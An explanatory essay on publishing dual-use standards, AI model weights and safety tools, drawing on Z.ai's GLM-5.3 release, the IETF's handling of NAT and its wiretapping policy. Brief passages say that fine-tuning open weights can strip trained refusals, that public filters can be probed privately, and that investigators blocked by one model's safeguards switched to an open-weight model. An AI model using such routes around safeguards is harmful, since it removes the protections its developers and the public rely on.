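# Deciding Whether to Publish Technical Standards, AI Models and Safety Tools That Can Be Misused

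## What can be published, and the choices open to the publisher

Organisations that write technical standards, train AI models or build tools for testing those models sometimes expect some people to misuse their work. They then have to decide whether to publish it anyway, and if so in what form and to whom. Engineers who write Internet standards were arguing over such decisions in the 1990s. AI developers face much the same argument now that their models can help people break into computers.

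In August 2026, Z.ai, a Chinese AI company also known as Zhipu AI, planned to publish the weights of its new model GLM-5.3. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are enough to run and modify it. But GLM-5.3 had turned out to be very good at attacking software. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and meanwhile let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

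Whether Z.ai chose well depends on how much good publishing the weights does, how much harm it adds, and what others would have done if Z.ai had not published them. A standards body with a contested protocol and a researcher with a new tool that tests AI systems by attacking them have to weigh the same factors.

### Standards, models and safety tools

A technical standard is a written specification that companies can implement separately and still have their products work together. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the standards for the Internet's core protocols, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes the specifications that browsers follow. Besides making products interoperable, publishing a standard makes its design the default, since a company that needs something of the kind will usually take the design everyone else is using. It also shows that the issuing body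 approves of the design.

Mark Nottingham, an engineer who has long worked on Internet standards, thinks these effects make standards bodies a type of regulator. In *Technical Standards Bodies are Regulators* (2023), he points out that nobody has to adopt an Internet standard, but once nearly everyone has, a holdout must follow it to take part. Because the body cannot impose its design, wide adoption also counts as qualified proof that people cooperated, which gives the standard legitimacy. So a standards body that expects misuse risks normalizing a technique as well as leaking it, though competent engineers may know it already.

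The weights are the part of an AI model that matters most for misuse, because anyone who downloads them gets a working capability without needing to understand how it works. Developers often describe such releases as "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer "open-weight" in *Beyond the Binary*, because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code. Without the data and code, outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can still train it further on examples of their own choosing (fine-tuning), which costs much less than the original training and can remove the refusals the developer trained into it.

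Safety tooling covers the software, data and models that people use to test, monitor or filter AI systems. Publishing it mainly spreads a method. A test of whether a model can break into a computer consists of break-in tasks and an automatic way to score them, and a developer could train a model on the same package. Axios reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Publishing a filter lets attackers run their own copy and try inputs in private until one gets through.

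### Dual-use and information hazards

Something is dual-use if it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes and there is no technical way to separate the two in advance. Finding software flaws is a clear example, because a maintainer who wants to repair a flaw and an intruder who wants to exploit it begin with the same search, and often with the same request to a model. This overlap hindered Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open-weight models, when it investigated a breach of its own systems in 2026. Axios reported that safeguards on leading US models blocked the investigators' requests, and that they turned to GLM-5.2, the open-weight predecessor of GLM-5.3.

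Attackers and defenders both benefit, but the effects do not necessarily cancel out. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender has to guard every route, and that AI tools are not yet reliable enough for defenders to trust them fully in the systems most likely to be attacked. Zhang also cites early polling of experts that leaned towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they granted that defenders gain too. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

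A related term is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in "Information Hazards" (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The harm need not involve bad intent. Bostrom listed many types, three of which are useful here. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard exists when the general idea can be harmful even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public.

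Attention hazards complicate the common defence that the material is already public. A little-known technique may sit in an old conference paper for years with no consequences. If a respected body then writes it up, readers learn that this technique, out of hundreds, is worth their time. Bostrom's definition fits model weights less well, because weights aren't really a true statement about anything, and a person who uses a model to write an attack may learn nothing from it. Publishing weights is more like supplying skilled labour than supplying a fact, so arguments about free access to knowledge only partly apply.

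### How a standards body publishes without endorsing

The IETF publishes its documents as RFCs ("Requests for Comments"), in a numbered series that it shares with several related bodies. Only some RFCs are standards. In 1996 the IETF set out the categories in RFC 2026, and *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft replacement, keeps them.

A specification enters the IETF standards track as a Proposed Standard. Its design should be stable and have had significant review, but the IETF does not usually require anyone to have built it. To become an Internet Standard, it needs at least two independent implementations that work together, along with widespread deployment. These tests cover technical quality, use and community support but not likely misuse, so misuse comes up mostly through objections during review.

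Three categories of RFC are outside the standards track, and documents in them are not Internet Standards "in any sense". Experimental RFCs typically record part of a research or development effort. Informational RFCs allow useful documents from many sources to be published promptly. Historic RFCs are specifications that a newer one has superseded or that are otherwise obsolete. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG, 2014), the committee of IETF managers that approves standards, noted that an RFC can also be published as Historic from the start, usually to document ideas that people considered and discarded, so a standards body can permanently record a design and reject it in the same document.

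The separate Best Current Practice series covers recommended practices and statements of principle. Its documents go through much the same approval as a Proposed Standard, so it is not a softer category.

The IETF's consensus requirement makes the separation between describing and endorsing less clear. Before the IESG approves a standard, it issues a "Last Call", which gives anyone at least two weeks to comment. The IESG then decides, and it may choose a different category from the one the authors requested. But Salz and Bradner also state that every document on the IETF's own stream needs IETF consensus, including Informational and Experimental RFCs. An Informational RFC from the IETF therefore has the community's agreement, if only that the document is worth publishing.

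Authors who want more distance from the IETF can publish through the other streams, which belong to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), to the IETF's research counterpart, and to an editor who takes independent submissions. Documents from these streams cannot become Internet Standards. *RFC Streams, Headers, and Boilerplates* (Halpern, Daigle and Kolkman, 2016), which sets the wording of the status notices, is an IAB document, and the IETF's online catalogue labels it "not endorsed by the IETF".

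The IETF can separate description from advice even within a standard. Salz and Bradner distinguish a technical specification, which describes how a protocol works, from an applicability statement, which says when to use it. An applicability statement can label a protocol required, recommended or elective. Two other labels, "limited use" and "not recommended", cover protocols outside the standards track. The IETF drew on the broader distinction between description and advice in 2000, when it declined to write wiretapping functions into its standards.

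Many readers may not notice these labels. RFC 1796, from 1995, is titled "Not All RFCs are Standards", which suggests that plenty of people had missed the difference. If Nottingham is right that standards become binding through adoption, an Informational protocol that every vendor implements will end up with most of the force of a standard.

### From closed models to open weights

AI developers have no equivalent of the Informational RFC, but they can vary how much of a model they release and to whom. "The Gradient of Generative AI Release" (2023), an influential paper by Irene Solaiman, then at Hugging Face, replaces the choice between open and closed with six steps: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Zhang uses a similar spectrum and treats the public release of the weights as the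 critical boundary. The main positions today are roughly as follows.

| Form of release | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Nothing | Use the model internally, or release it later |
| Limited access | Vetted users send requests | Monitor each user and withdraw access |
| Public app or programming interface | Anyone who signs up sends requests | Monitor use, change filters, close accounts, shut the service down |
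| Open weights | Anyone runs, copies and alters the model | Publish a new version, which users may ignore |
| Open weights with training data and code | Anyone also studies and repeats the training | The same as with open weights |

In a staged release, developers widen access in steps and use the time between them to watch for problems and prepare defences. Z.ai's two weeks of partner access were a very short staged release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws and have set no date for lifting that requirement. Developers can also share a model's results, so that others benefit without needing the weights. Z.ai, for example, offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs.

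A developer can also publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms have much effect, and point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence explicitly prohibited.

Özcan and colleagues want the degree of openness to depend on demonstrated safety, with stricter conditions for more capable models. This seems a sensible direction, but the evidence it requires may not exist. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, a strict reading of the rule would block every powerful open-weight release, and a loose reading would let a developer pass by failing to find a problem. Most practical proposals call for something weaker,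 such as an estimate of marginal risk, which is the misuse that a release makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow.

### What a publisher can take back

The developer of a closed model can cut off a user the same day it spots abuse. This stops only future use of the model, so an attacker who has already obtained a working exploit still has it.

A standards body can withdraw its approval, though slowly. The IESG retires a standard by moving it to Historic, after the same public Last Call as for any other standards decision. The text and the products people built from it stay available. Salz and Bradner allow an old version to remain a standard beside its replacement when too many systems depend on it. Nottingham writes that "once code is deployed, we lose control". Internet users don't all switch over on the same day, so engineers have to work around whatever people already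 run.

Model weights cannot be recalled, even through a slow procedure. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), has shown 410,074 downloads in one month and listed 37 compressed versions of the model, which need less memory to run. The download figure surely overstates the number of people using it, since automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly and KIberblick put the minimum hardware requirement at 217 gigabytes. But anyone with a surviving copy can share it again, and Z.ai cannot find every copy. Published safety tools are similarly hard to withdraw. Their developers can stop maintaining them, and an outdated filter becomes less useful, but the method remains known.

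A developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot withdraw published ones, which is a reason to start with a narrower release when the risks are unclear. That reason weakens as the drawbacks of delay grow, because defenders go without the model in the meantime and a rival may publish something similar. Refusing to standardise can also be hard to undo, since vendors may build their own versions that later standards have to accommodate. Irreversibility by itself therefore doesn't settle the decision, and a publisher still has to work through the questions below, roughly in order.

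| Question | Where it has come up |
|---|---|
| Would refusing stop the spread? | Network address translation |
| Can a body describe a technology without endorsing it? | Wiretapping and secret radio encryption |
| Would taking part make the design safer? | Copy protection and identity checks in browsers |
| Can publication come before the security is settled? | The Model Context Protocol |
| What would the release add to misuse? | Tests of AI models before release |
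| Will others publish anyway? | Competition between AI developers |
| Who should get access first, and for how long? | Limited access and staged release |
| Which safeguards survive publication? | GLM-5.3 |
| Do safety tools need different treatment? | Tests, filters and research software |

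## Would refusing stop the spread? The case of network address translation

Refusing to publish a technology may change very little if other people can build and install it without the publisher's help. One example is network address translation (NAT), which lets many computers share one Internet address. In the 1990s many IETF engineers thought NAT would damage the Internet, and the organisation did not standardise it. Manufacturers built it anyway, and it is now in almost every home and office network.

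The engineers mostly feared damage to the Internet's design rather than malicious use. NAT hides which computer behind a shared address sent a given packet. Egevang and Francis (1994), in *The IP Network Address Translator (NAT)*, the first RFC on the technique, noted that this helps privacy but makes it harder to trace someone who attacks other machines or sends junk mail. Few people argued about that at the time, so the case is better evidence on whether refusal works than on how to weigh misuse.

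### How NAT works

Every device on the Internet originally had its own number, an IP address, and any device could send a packet of data to any other. Addresses in version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) are 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. By the early 1990s engineers could see that this would not be enough.

With NAT, a home or office network needs only one public address. The devices inside use private addresses, from ranges that the IETF reserved for them. The largest range covers every address beginning with 10, about 16 million addresses. Any number of networks can use the same range, because a private address identifies a device only within its own network.

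The router at the edge of the network tells the devices apart by port number, a 16-bit number in each packet that normally tells a computer which of its programs the packet belongs to. Educated Guesswork's *Everything you never knew about NATs and wish you hadn't asked*, a blog post from 2023, gives an example with two computers behind a home router whose public address is 192.0.2.1:

1. The computer at private address 10.0.0.3 sends a packet to a web server from its port 1111.
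2. The router picks an unused public port, 1234, and records the pairing in a mapping table.
3. The router replaces the sender's address and port in the packet with 192.0.2.1 and 1234, corrects the checksums that guard against corruption, and sends the packet on.
4. The server replies to 192.0.2.1, port 1234, which is the only sender it knows of. The router looks up port 1234, puts the private address and port back, and delivers the reply.

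The other computer can use its own port 1111 at the same time, because the router gives it a different public port:

| Private address and port | Public address and port |
|---|---|
| 10.0.0.3, port 1111 | 192.0.2.1, port 1234 |
| 10.0.0.2, port 1111 | 192.0.2.1, port 5678 |

If an outside computer sends a packet to a public port that isn't in the table, the router drops it because it has no record of which device should get it. Entries also expire after a period without traffic. A device behind the router therefore has to send the first packet of any connection. This works for web browsing, where the visitor's device always starts the connection, but it is a serious problem for Internet telephone calls, because a device behind the router also has to be able to receive them.

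### Why many IETF engineers opposed it

According to Educated Guesswork, NAT met resistance for two main reasons. It rewrites packets, which the Internet was designed to carry unchanged from one end to the other. It also kept IPv4 in use longer, when engineers wanted everyone to move to its successor, IPv6, whose 128-bit addresses would let every device have its own again.

The first objection had practical consequences. Hain (2000), in *Architectural Implications of NAT*, argued that much of the Internet's success came from how easily people could run a new application on two computers without upgrading anything in between. With NAT, they can't do this if the application's messages contain IP addresses, because the router has to support the application too.

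An early case was FTP, the standard file transfer protocol, which sends the computer's IP address as text inside the message, so the router has to find and replace it. Egevang and Francis pointed out that replacing 10.18.177.42 with 193.45.228.137 adds two characters to the message. This throws off the running count of bytes that both ends use to keep the connection in order, so the router has to keep correcting the count. If the user encrypts the connection, the router can't read the address and the transfer fails.

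NAT also interfered with IPsec, a set of protocols for securing Internet traffic. Part of IPsec lets the recipient check that nobody has altered a packet's addresses in transit. NAT alters those addresses, so the check fails. NAT made connections less reliable too. An ordinary router can resume forwarding packets after a restart, but a NAT router that loses its table breaks every connection passing through it.

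Hain, who then worked at Microsoft, listed real advantages of NAT, such as letting a company change Internet provider without renumbering its whole network. He complained that both sides argued with religious fervour, and said that some opponents saw NAT as "a weed which is destined to choke out continued Internet development". He himself thought NAT was a diversion that helped more people get online for the time being, and that IPv6 was the long-term solution.

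### How NAT spread without a standard

Egevang and Francis had presented NAT as a stopgap. Their ten-page memo, an Informational RFC, warned that NAT's drawbacks made it unsuitable in the long term and perhaps even in the short term. They said only experiments would show whether it was suitable. They also noted that a network could install NAT without changing any other computers or routers. This feature would make NAT so hard to stop.

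The IETF kept publishing documents about NAT without standardising it. ICIR's *Information on NAT* lists the early RFCs, most of them Informational documents from the late 1990s. One exception is a 1998 Proposed Standard that adapted FTP to work with NAT and IPv6, so the IETF was willing to standardise a way of coping with NAT before it would standardise NAT itself. *Traditional IP Network Address Translator (Traditional NAT)* (Srisuresh and Egevang, 2001) replaced the 1994 memo and was also only Informational.

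By then the labels made little difference to sales. In 2000, Hain described NAT's use as becoming widespread. CircleID's *NAT*, a post from around 2003 urging people to avoid the technique, cited an estimate that 70% of Fortune 1000 companies had deployed it. That figure deserves some caution because it comes second-hand from an advocate, but the network engineer Geoff Huston also found NAT close to universal a year later. According to Huston's *Anatomy* (2004), the IETF held back from standardising NAT for many years because it thought a standard would encourage a technology it considered undesirable. Companies deployed NAT for reasons unrelated to the IETF, and each manufacturer had to guess how its routers should behave in situations that the 1994 memo did not cover.

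The guesses differed. Huston wrote that NAT behaviour reportedly varied even between models from the same manufacturer.

### What the missing standard cost

An Internet call between two people, Ana and Ben, shows why these differences mattered. Each is behind a NAT router, so neither can simply ring the other. Ana's router has the public address 192.0.2.1 and Ben's has 198.51.100.7. Their calling programs get help from a server that both can reach:

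1. Ana's program sends a packet to the server. Her router assigns it public port 6000, and the server tells her program that the packet came from 192.0.2.1, port 6000.
2. Ben's program does the same and learns that its public address and port are 198.51.100.7 and 7000.
3. The server gives each program the other's public address and port.
4. Ana's program starts sending packets to Ben's port 7000, and Ben's program starts sending packets to Ana's port 6000.

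If both routers keep the same public port for every destination, the call succeeds. Ana's packets leave from port 6000 and Ben's from port 7000, as the other side expects. A router may drop the first packet from the other side, but once its own user has sent a packet there, it treats incoming packets from that side as replies and lets them in.

Now suppose that Ana's router assigns a new public port for each destination. Her packets to Ben leave from port 6001. Ben's program is still sending to port 6000, which her router opened only for the server, so her router drops his packets. If Ben's router accepts packets only from the exact address and port that he has sent to, it drops hers too, because they come from port 6001. Ana and Ben hear nothing, even though their programs did the same as before. If Ben's router checked only the address, it would let Ana's packets in, and his program could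 then reply to port 6001. So whether two people can talk depends on the combination of routers they own.

When a direct call fails, the programs can send everything through a relay, a computer that each program contacts from inside its own network. Somebody has to run the relay and pay for its capacity. In *Network Address Translation (NAT) Behavioral Requirements for Unicast UDP*, Audet and Jennings (2007) called relays "very often impractical".

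They also explained that changing the port with each destination does not make a router more secure. Its security depends on which incoming packets it lets through, which is a separate decision. The manufacturer's choice to change ports therefore broke Ana's call without making her router more secure, and a short standard could have ruled it out.

Without a standard, application developers had to work out what each router was doing. In 2003 the IETF published STUN, a protocol for this. As Huston describes it, a program asks a STUN server which address and port its packet came from. If the answer differs from the program's own address and port, a NAT router is on the path. The program then asks the server to reply from a different address. If the reply arrives, the router is letting any outside computer use the open port. If not, the program contacts the server's second address and checks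 whether its own public port has changed, as Ana's did. A further test shows how strictly the router checks the sender's port.

Even then, the test result could be wrong by the time someone made a call, because some routers behaved differently when two computers in the same house happened to choose the same port.

The IETF's main fix was Audet and Jennings's document, a Best Current Practice published in January 2007, more than twelve years after the first memo. Its first rule requires a router to keep the same public port for every destination, which lets Ana's call through. It also forbids routers from giving two computers the same public port in a way that makes most applications fail. *Updates to NAT Behavioral Requirements* (Penno, 2016) revised these rules. But people already owned huge numbers of routers that did not follow them, and no committee could change those routers.

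### Why the IETF missed its chance

Three misjudgements help explain the delay. The first was that engineers expected IPv6 far too soon. The 1994 memo offered NAT as relief until a longer-term solution was ready, and the IETF set up its working group for the new protocol that same year. That group was still completing its protocol work in 2007. According to Educated Guesswork, well under half of Internet traffic used IPv6 in 2023, more than 25 years after the IETF first specified it. The post also reports that about 79% of the top 1,000 websites supported TLS 1.3, an encryption protocol released in 2018, while only 44% supported IPv6. It notes that this comparison is a little unfair, because websites can adopt TLS 1.3 by updating software, while IPv6 also requires changes to network connections. Engineers should have expected IPv6 to spread slowly for the same reason.

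Many engineers also treated direct communication between any two devices as an absolute rule. It was a good design principle, and most of the problems Hain described did come from breaking it. However, once people had started buying NAT routers, engineers needed to compare good NATs with bad ones. Those who regarded every NAT as a mistake because it broke the rule had little reason to make that comparison, or to work out which port a NAT should assign.

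The third misjudgement was believing that NAT needed no standard because any network could install it on its own. Ana's router can translate her packets without any coordination with Ben's, but those packets still have to get through Ben's router, and both routers have to work with a calling program that somebody else wrote.

### A test for whether refusal can work

A standards body that is thinking of refusing can turn this history into three questions.

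**Can one party deploy it alone?** A single network owner could deploy NAT without waiting for others. Refusing to publish a specification is more effective when a technology depends on many organisations making the same change, because they find it hard to coordinate without one. SCTP, a newer protocol for carrying data between computers, depended on this kind of change. NAT routers did not support it and each would have needed new code, so SCTP did not work for a large share of users, which hindered its spread. Developers eventually got around this by wrapping SCTP inside UDP, an older protocol that the routers already handled. A decider should therefore consider likely workarounds as well as the original design.

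It also matters whether one party can *build* the technology alone. NAT was easy to invent. Egevang and Francis wrote that they had long thought they were the only ones with the idea, and they had two working implementations when the memo came out. Technology that takes rare expertise or a very large budget is easier to hold back, at least until a rival develops its own. That possibility is a central worry for AI developers.

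**Do adopters benefit immediately?** A company that installed NAT could immediately connect hundreds of computers with very few public addresses, and could change provider more easily. The problems appeared years later, when Internet telephony and other direct connections became popular, and mostly affected application developers and people at the other end of the call. Warnings about harm to the Internet as a whole are unlikely to stop a buyer who gets most of the benefit and suffers little of the harm.

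**Will the preferred alternative arrive in time?** Refusal is easier to sustain if people can soon get what they need in another way. An estimate of how soon should include the time people need to adopt the alternative, as well as the time needed to write its specification. IPv6 did badly on both of the earlier questions, because much of its benefit depended on other people adopting it and it offered little immediate benefit to networks that already had enough IPv4 addresses.

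For NAT, the answers to the three questions are yes, yes and no, the combination in which refusing is least likely to stop something. The first two answers were already in the 1994 memo, and only the third required a forecast.

The test is only a rule of thumb, since it comes mostly from one case, and it does not settle whether to publish. An organization may refuse because it does not want to approve of something, as the IETF did over wiretapping, even if it expects others to go ahead. Slowing a technology can also be worthwhile if people use the time to prepare. The IETF gained little from its delay with NAT because it spent much of that time hoping NAT would go away.

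### The same argument over IPv6

IPv6 has enough addresses for every device, which removes the original reason for NAT. The CircleID post claimed that adopting IPv6 would make NAT unnecessary. Some readers replied that they liked how NAT hid their internal networks, and others answered that a properly configured firewall gives the same protection. Huston had found a few IPv6 NAT products already on sale in 2004, although there was no standard for them and no shortage of IPv6 addresses.

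From late 2008 IETF participants debated whether to standardise these products. IT World Canada's *IETF* reported on a session in San Francisco where Margaret Wasserman, co-author of a proposal for IPv6 NAT, argued that vendors would build it whatever the IETF did. She said the IETF could either document a consistent design or watch incompatible versions spread again, and that she disliked both options. Brian Carpenter, a former IETF chair, wanted a simple specification within six months. Hain, by then at Cisco, thought IPv6 NAT would add complexity and should go no further than experiments.

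*IAB Thoughts on IPv6 Network Address Translation* (Thaler, Zhang and Lebovitz, 2010) gave the Internet Architecture Board's view of why network managers wanted NAT when they no longer needed to save addresses. It identified three main benefits. NAT spares a network from renumbering when it changes provider. It lets a network connect to several providers at once without adding to the load on the Internet's central routing tables. It also lets customers' home networks all look the same, which makes them easier for Internet providers to support. The security case for NAT was weaker, because a firewall can block unwanted connections without translating addresses.

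Thaler and colleagues thought the debate focused too much on the benefits to networks that install NAT and too little on its effects on everyone else. They considered IPv6 NAT undesirable but expected some people to deploy it unless better solutions appeared. They advised limiting the damage by requiring any solution, including one that used translation, to preserve "end-to-end transparency". A translation could meet this requirement if something reversed it before the packet reached the other end.

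In 2011 the IETF published RFC 6296, an Experimental document describing a narrower design. The design replaces only the first part of an address, which identifies the network, and gives each internal address one matching external address. Ports stay the same and the router doesn't need a table of connections. An outside computer can therefore start a connection if the firewall allows it, and Ana's port problem doesn't arise. Applications that send addresses inside their messages can still break. The Experimental label was close to what Hain had asked for, and vendors got the common design Wasserman wanted.

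Judged by the three questions, refusal seems to have had slightly better prospects this time. One network could still install NAT without the others, but the immediate benefit was smaller because addresses were plentiful. Some users also had alternatives already. Many large companies could get addresses that they kept when they changed provider, but smaller ones often could not, so there was still enough demand to make a complete refusal risky.

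### Could an early standard have made things worse?

The engineers who held back had a serious argument. If a standard had made NAT work better in the 1990s, people would have had even less reason to switch to IPv6. Hain thought NAT had already delayed IPv6 by relieving the shortage of addresses and drawing engineers' attention away from the longer-term solution, though he said the extent of the delay was difficult to judge. A standard would also have signalled the IETF's approval, which might have persuaded some cautious buyers to adopt NAT.

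Hain's comparison, though, was with a world in which nobody had defined NAT. The IETF could not choose that world, because several people had invented NAT independently and vendors were willing to sell it. It could only choose between consistent and inconsistent NAT routers, and the evidence for the engineers' argument is weaker for that choice. NAT became nearly universal without a standard, so few cautious buyers were left to persuade. The inconsistent behaviour also put little pressure on buyers, since a company with working email and web access had no reason to adopt IPv6 just because somebody else's calling program had failed.

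Later events support the same conclusion. When addresses ran short, many Internet providers put large NAT systems in their own networks, often in addition to the NAT in customers' home routers. In 2012 the IETF reserved a block of addresses for this use, while stating that it remained committed to IPv6. Some providers gave customers IPv6 addresses and used translation to reach older IPv4 sites, so NAT also helped with the transition it had supposedly blocked. Hain had foreseen this possibility in 2000.

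There is also good evidence that vendors would have followed a standard. Audet and Jennings reported in 2007 that many of the major manufacturers wanted to sell predictable routers that did as little harm to applications as possible, but were unsure how. Manufacturers might have been less cooperative in the rush of the 1990s, but they seem to have made bad choices mostly because they lacked the guidance a standard would have given them.

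A better objection to a very early standard is that nobody yet knew what to put in it. The 1994 memo expected experiments to reveal more of NAT's problems, and Hain thought that some would appear only in very large deployments. STUN's original names for the different types of NAT proved so inadequate that Audet and Jennings abandoned them. A standard from 1995 could easily have required the wrong behaviour, perhaps even the port assignment that broke Ana's call.

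By 2000 engineers knew much more, and even Hain, in a document arguing against NAT, asked for "strong applicability statements, clearly declaring what works and what does not". The IETF could have issued such advice while still recommending IPv6, and router manufacturers would have had guidance to follow six years earlier.

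## Describing a technology without endorsing it: wiretapping and secret radio encryption

In 1999, the IETF had to decide whether to write wiretapping functions into its protocols. It refused, but encouraged companies that built such functions to publish how they worked. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), by contrast, approved encryption for TETRA, a radio system for police and emergency services, but kept the algorithms secret for about 25 years. Outsiders eventually found flaws in both a wiretapping design that Cisco published and ETSI's algorithms, but they had to break into a radio to study the algorithms.

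### How the question reached the IETF

Telephone equipment makers have long built wiretapping features into their products, often because the law requires them to help the police. When telephone calls began to move onto the Internet, IETF working groups started writing protocols for them. One group was designing how the parts of a distributed telephone switch communicate, and some of its members asked whether the standard should support wiretapping.

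The IETF had never added a wiretapping feature. In October 1999 the IESG concluded that the whole organisation, rather than one working group, should decide whether to do so, according to a message in ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions between the IETF and governments' policies*. The IETF's managers opened a mailing list called Raven to discuss it. Close to 500 people subscribed, and about a tenth of them posted.

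The argument continued at a plenary session in Washington that November, where 29 people spoke. Some said governments have no right to wiretap. Others thought somebody would build the features anyway, so the engineers who had developed the technology should do it. The session ended with a show of hands on whether to add the features, leave them out or abstain. Computerworld's *IETF shuns call for wiretapping protocol* reported that a majority rejected the proposal. According to the IETF's more careful account, many people spoke against the features and very few spoke strongly for them, but a sizable part of the audience abstained.

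The IAB and the IESG then announced in a policy, RFC 2804 (IETF, 2000), that the IETF would not consider requirements for wiretapping when it created or maintained standards.

### Why the IETF refused

The policy defines wiretapping fairly narrowly. A third party must deliberately target someone's communications and receive them without the sender or any recipient knowing, and the sender must normally expect privacy. The definition covers both legal and illegal wiretaps. It excludes a recipient passing on a private email and someone monitoring a large population at random.

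The IETF's first reason for refusing was that wiretapping laws vary widely between countries, while its standards apply everywhere. It thought bodies working under a single legal system were better placed to design features to meet that system's laws.

The IETF also argued that people with very different privacy needs share the same networks, so they are best served if everyone knows how secure a connection is. It wrote that "at the present stage of our ignorance" this meant making connections as free from security loopholes as possible.

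The IETF's argument about complexity was that a wiretapping function makes a system less secure even when nobody uses it. A wiretap has to work without alerting the people it targets. In an encrypted conference call, for example, the system must be able to give the key to an extra listener without the participants finding out, so the designers can't promise privacy even on a call that nobody is tapping. They also have to add code for the wiretap and protect access to it, and each addition can introduce mistakes.

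Another reason was that police often didn't need new features, because network operators could already copy unencrypted traffic with ordinary diagnostic tools. The IETF also saw no engineering solution that would let a third party read messages that the people at both ends had encrypted properly. As they revised the text, the leaders seem to have become less sure that existing tools were enough. In the January draft of *IETF Policy on Wiretapping*, Baker and Carpenter (2000) wrote that existing features "will be adequate" for the needs seen at present. The final version claims only that they "should be sufficient" in many cases.

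Finally, the IETF repeated its position from 1996 that users in all countries should have access to strong encryption.

The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong, because its members disagreed and nobody can tell from the packets whether a particular wiretap is moral. It also writes protocols without controlling who deploys them. This neutrality let people who disagreed about police powers support the same policy. Its leaders did warn that people tend to use effective tools for purposes their designers never intended, and that someone will sooner or later exploit a weakness in a security system.

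The policy's last point was that companies should openly describe any wiretapping mechanisms they build, so that as many people as possible can review them. The IETF called publishing these mechanisms and their known weaknesses "a Good Thing".

### Cisco publishes its wiretapping design

Fred Baker, a Cisco engineer, chaired the IETF when it adopted the policy. Four years later he and two colleagues took up its invitation. Baker, Foster and Sharp (2004), in *Cisco Architecture for Lawful Intercept in IP Networks*, published as RFC 3924, described how an Internet provider could carry out a court-ordered wiretap with Cisco equipment:

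1. A law enforcement agency presents its authorisation to the provider. Authorised staff enter the target, the type of interception and its duration into a computer called a mediation device.
2. The mediation device sends a request to a router, usually the one that connects the target to the provider's network.
3. The router forwards the target's packets as usual and sends copies to the mediation device.
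4. The mediation device puts the copies into the format that the country's authorities require and passes them on.

The designers assumed that some targets would know how to trace the route of their own traffic. They therefore placed the wiretap at a router that the packets already pass through, so the route doesn't change. Each wiretap also has a time limit, so it ends by itself if the mediation device fails.

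Only the exchanges with the agency differ between countries, so requests to the router and the copies it sends back can be the same everywhere. This weakens the IETF's argument about national laws, because it could have standardised the common part and left the rest to each country. The IETF's security arguments, however, apply just as much to the common part.

The IESG attached a prominent warning to the RFC, which made publication hard to mistake for approval. The warning stated that the document was not a candidate for any level of Internet Standard and that the decision to publish did not rest on an IETF review of its security. It also referred readers to the wiretapping policy.

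Publication still had some commercial value for Cisco. When an early draft appeared in April 2003, Donelan (2003) sent other network operators a message titled *Cisco Support for Lawful Intercept in IP Networks*, asking whether the design would work or "just result in buying more cisco equipment". He also asked whether anyone had received a real set of requirements from the FBI.

### What public review found

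Tom Cross, a security researcher at IBM, reviewed the design in 2010. Cross, in *Exploiting Lawful Intercept to Wiretap the Internet*, examined the RFC along with Cisco's configuration guides and tested some of its software. Cisco sent wiretap requests through SNMPv3, an IETF protocol that operators normally use to monitor and manage network equipment. Cross found six weaknesses:

- After a failed login, the router's reply revealed whether the user name or the password was wrong, which made both easier to guess.
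- A bug in many versions of SNMPv3 let an attacker in without the password. Vendors had fixed it in 2008, and most of the Cisco software with the wiretapping feature was unaffected, but some older versions were vulnerable.
- The routers did not report most failed logins, and whoever requested a wiretap could turn off the notifications about it.
- The person making the request could have the copies sent to any address on the Internet.
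- An attacker could forge the sender's address on a request.
- Encryption was optional.

Cross said in Route Fifty's *Lawful wiretap interfaces are vulnerable to unlawful exploits* (2010) that each weakness "probably isn't serious" by itself. Together, though, the weaknesses could let someone spy on a provider's customers without leaving a trace.

After his review, Cross recommended giving wiretap requests their own port so that operators could filter them, letting operators restrict where the copies go, and preventing the requester from switching off the notifications. He also worked out the safest way to set up the existing system, which was to combine an encrypted tunnel with a rule that accepted requests only from the mediation device. Cisco's guides did not describe this combination, and some of the advice on encryption appeared only in an expired draft. When Cross reported the missing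 login warnings, Cisco replied that the routers were behaving as expected and that its documentation was wrong.

Attackers could read the same RFC, and Cross's paper gave them a list of places to look. He reported no real attacks, which is only weak reassurance because an intruder could have hidden the evidence. But the most direct way in, the SNMPv3 bug, became public in 2008 and affected equipment from many companies, so attackers didn't need Cisco's design to learn of it. Operators could also act on most of Cross's advice straight away. Defenders probably gained more than attackers, and Cross thought that Cisco and the IETF had been right to publish.

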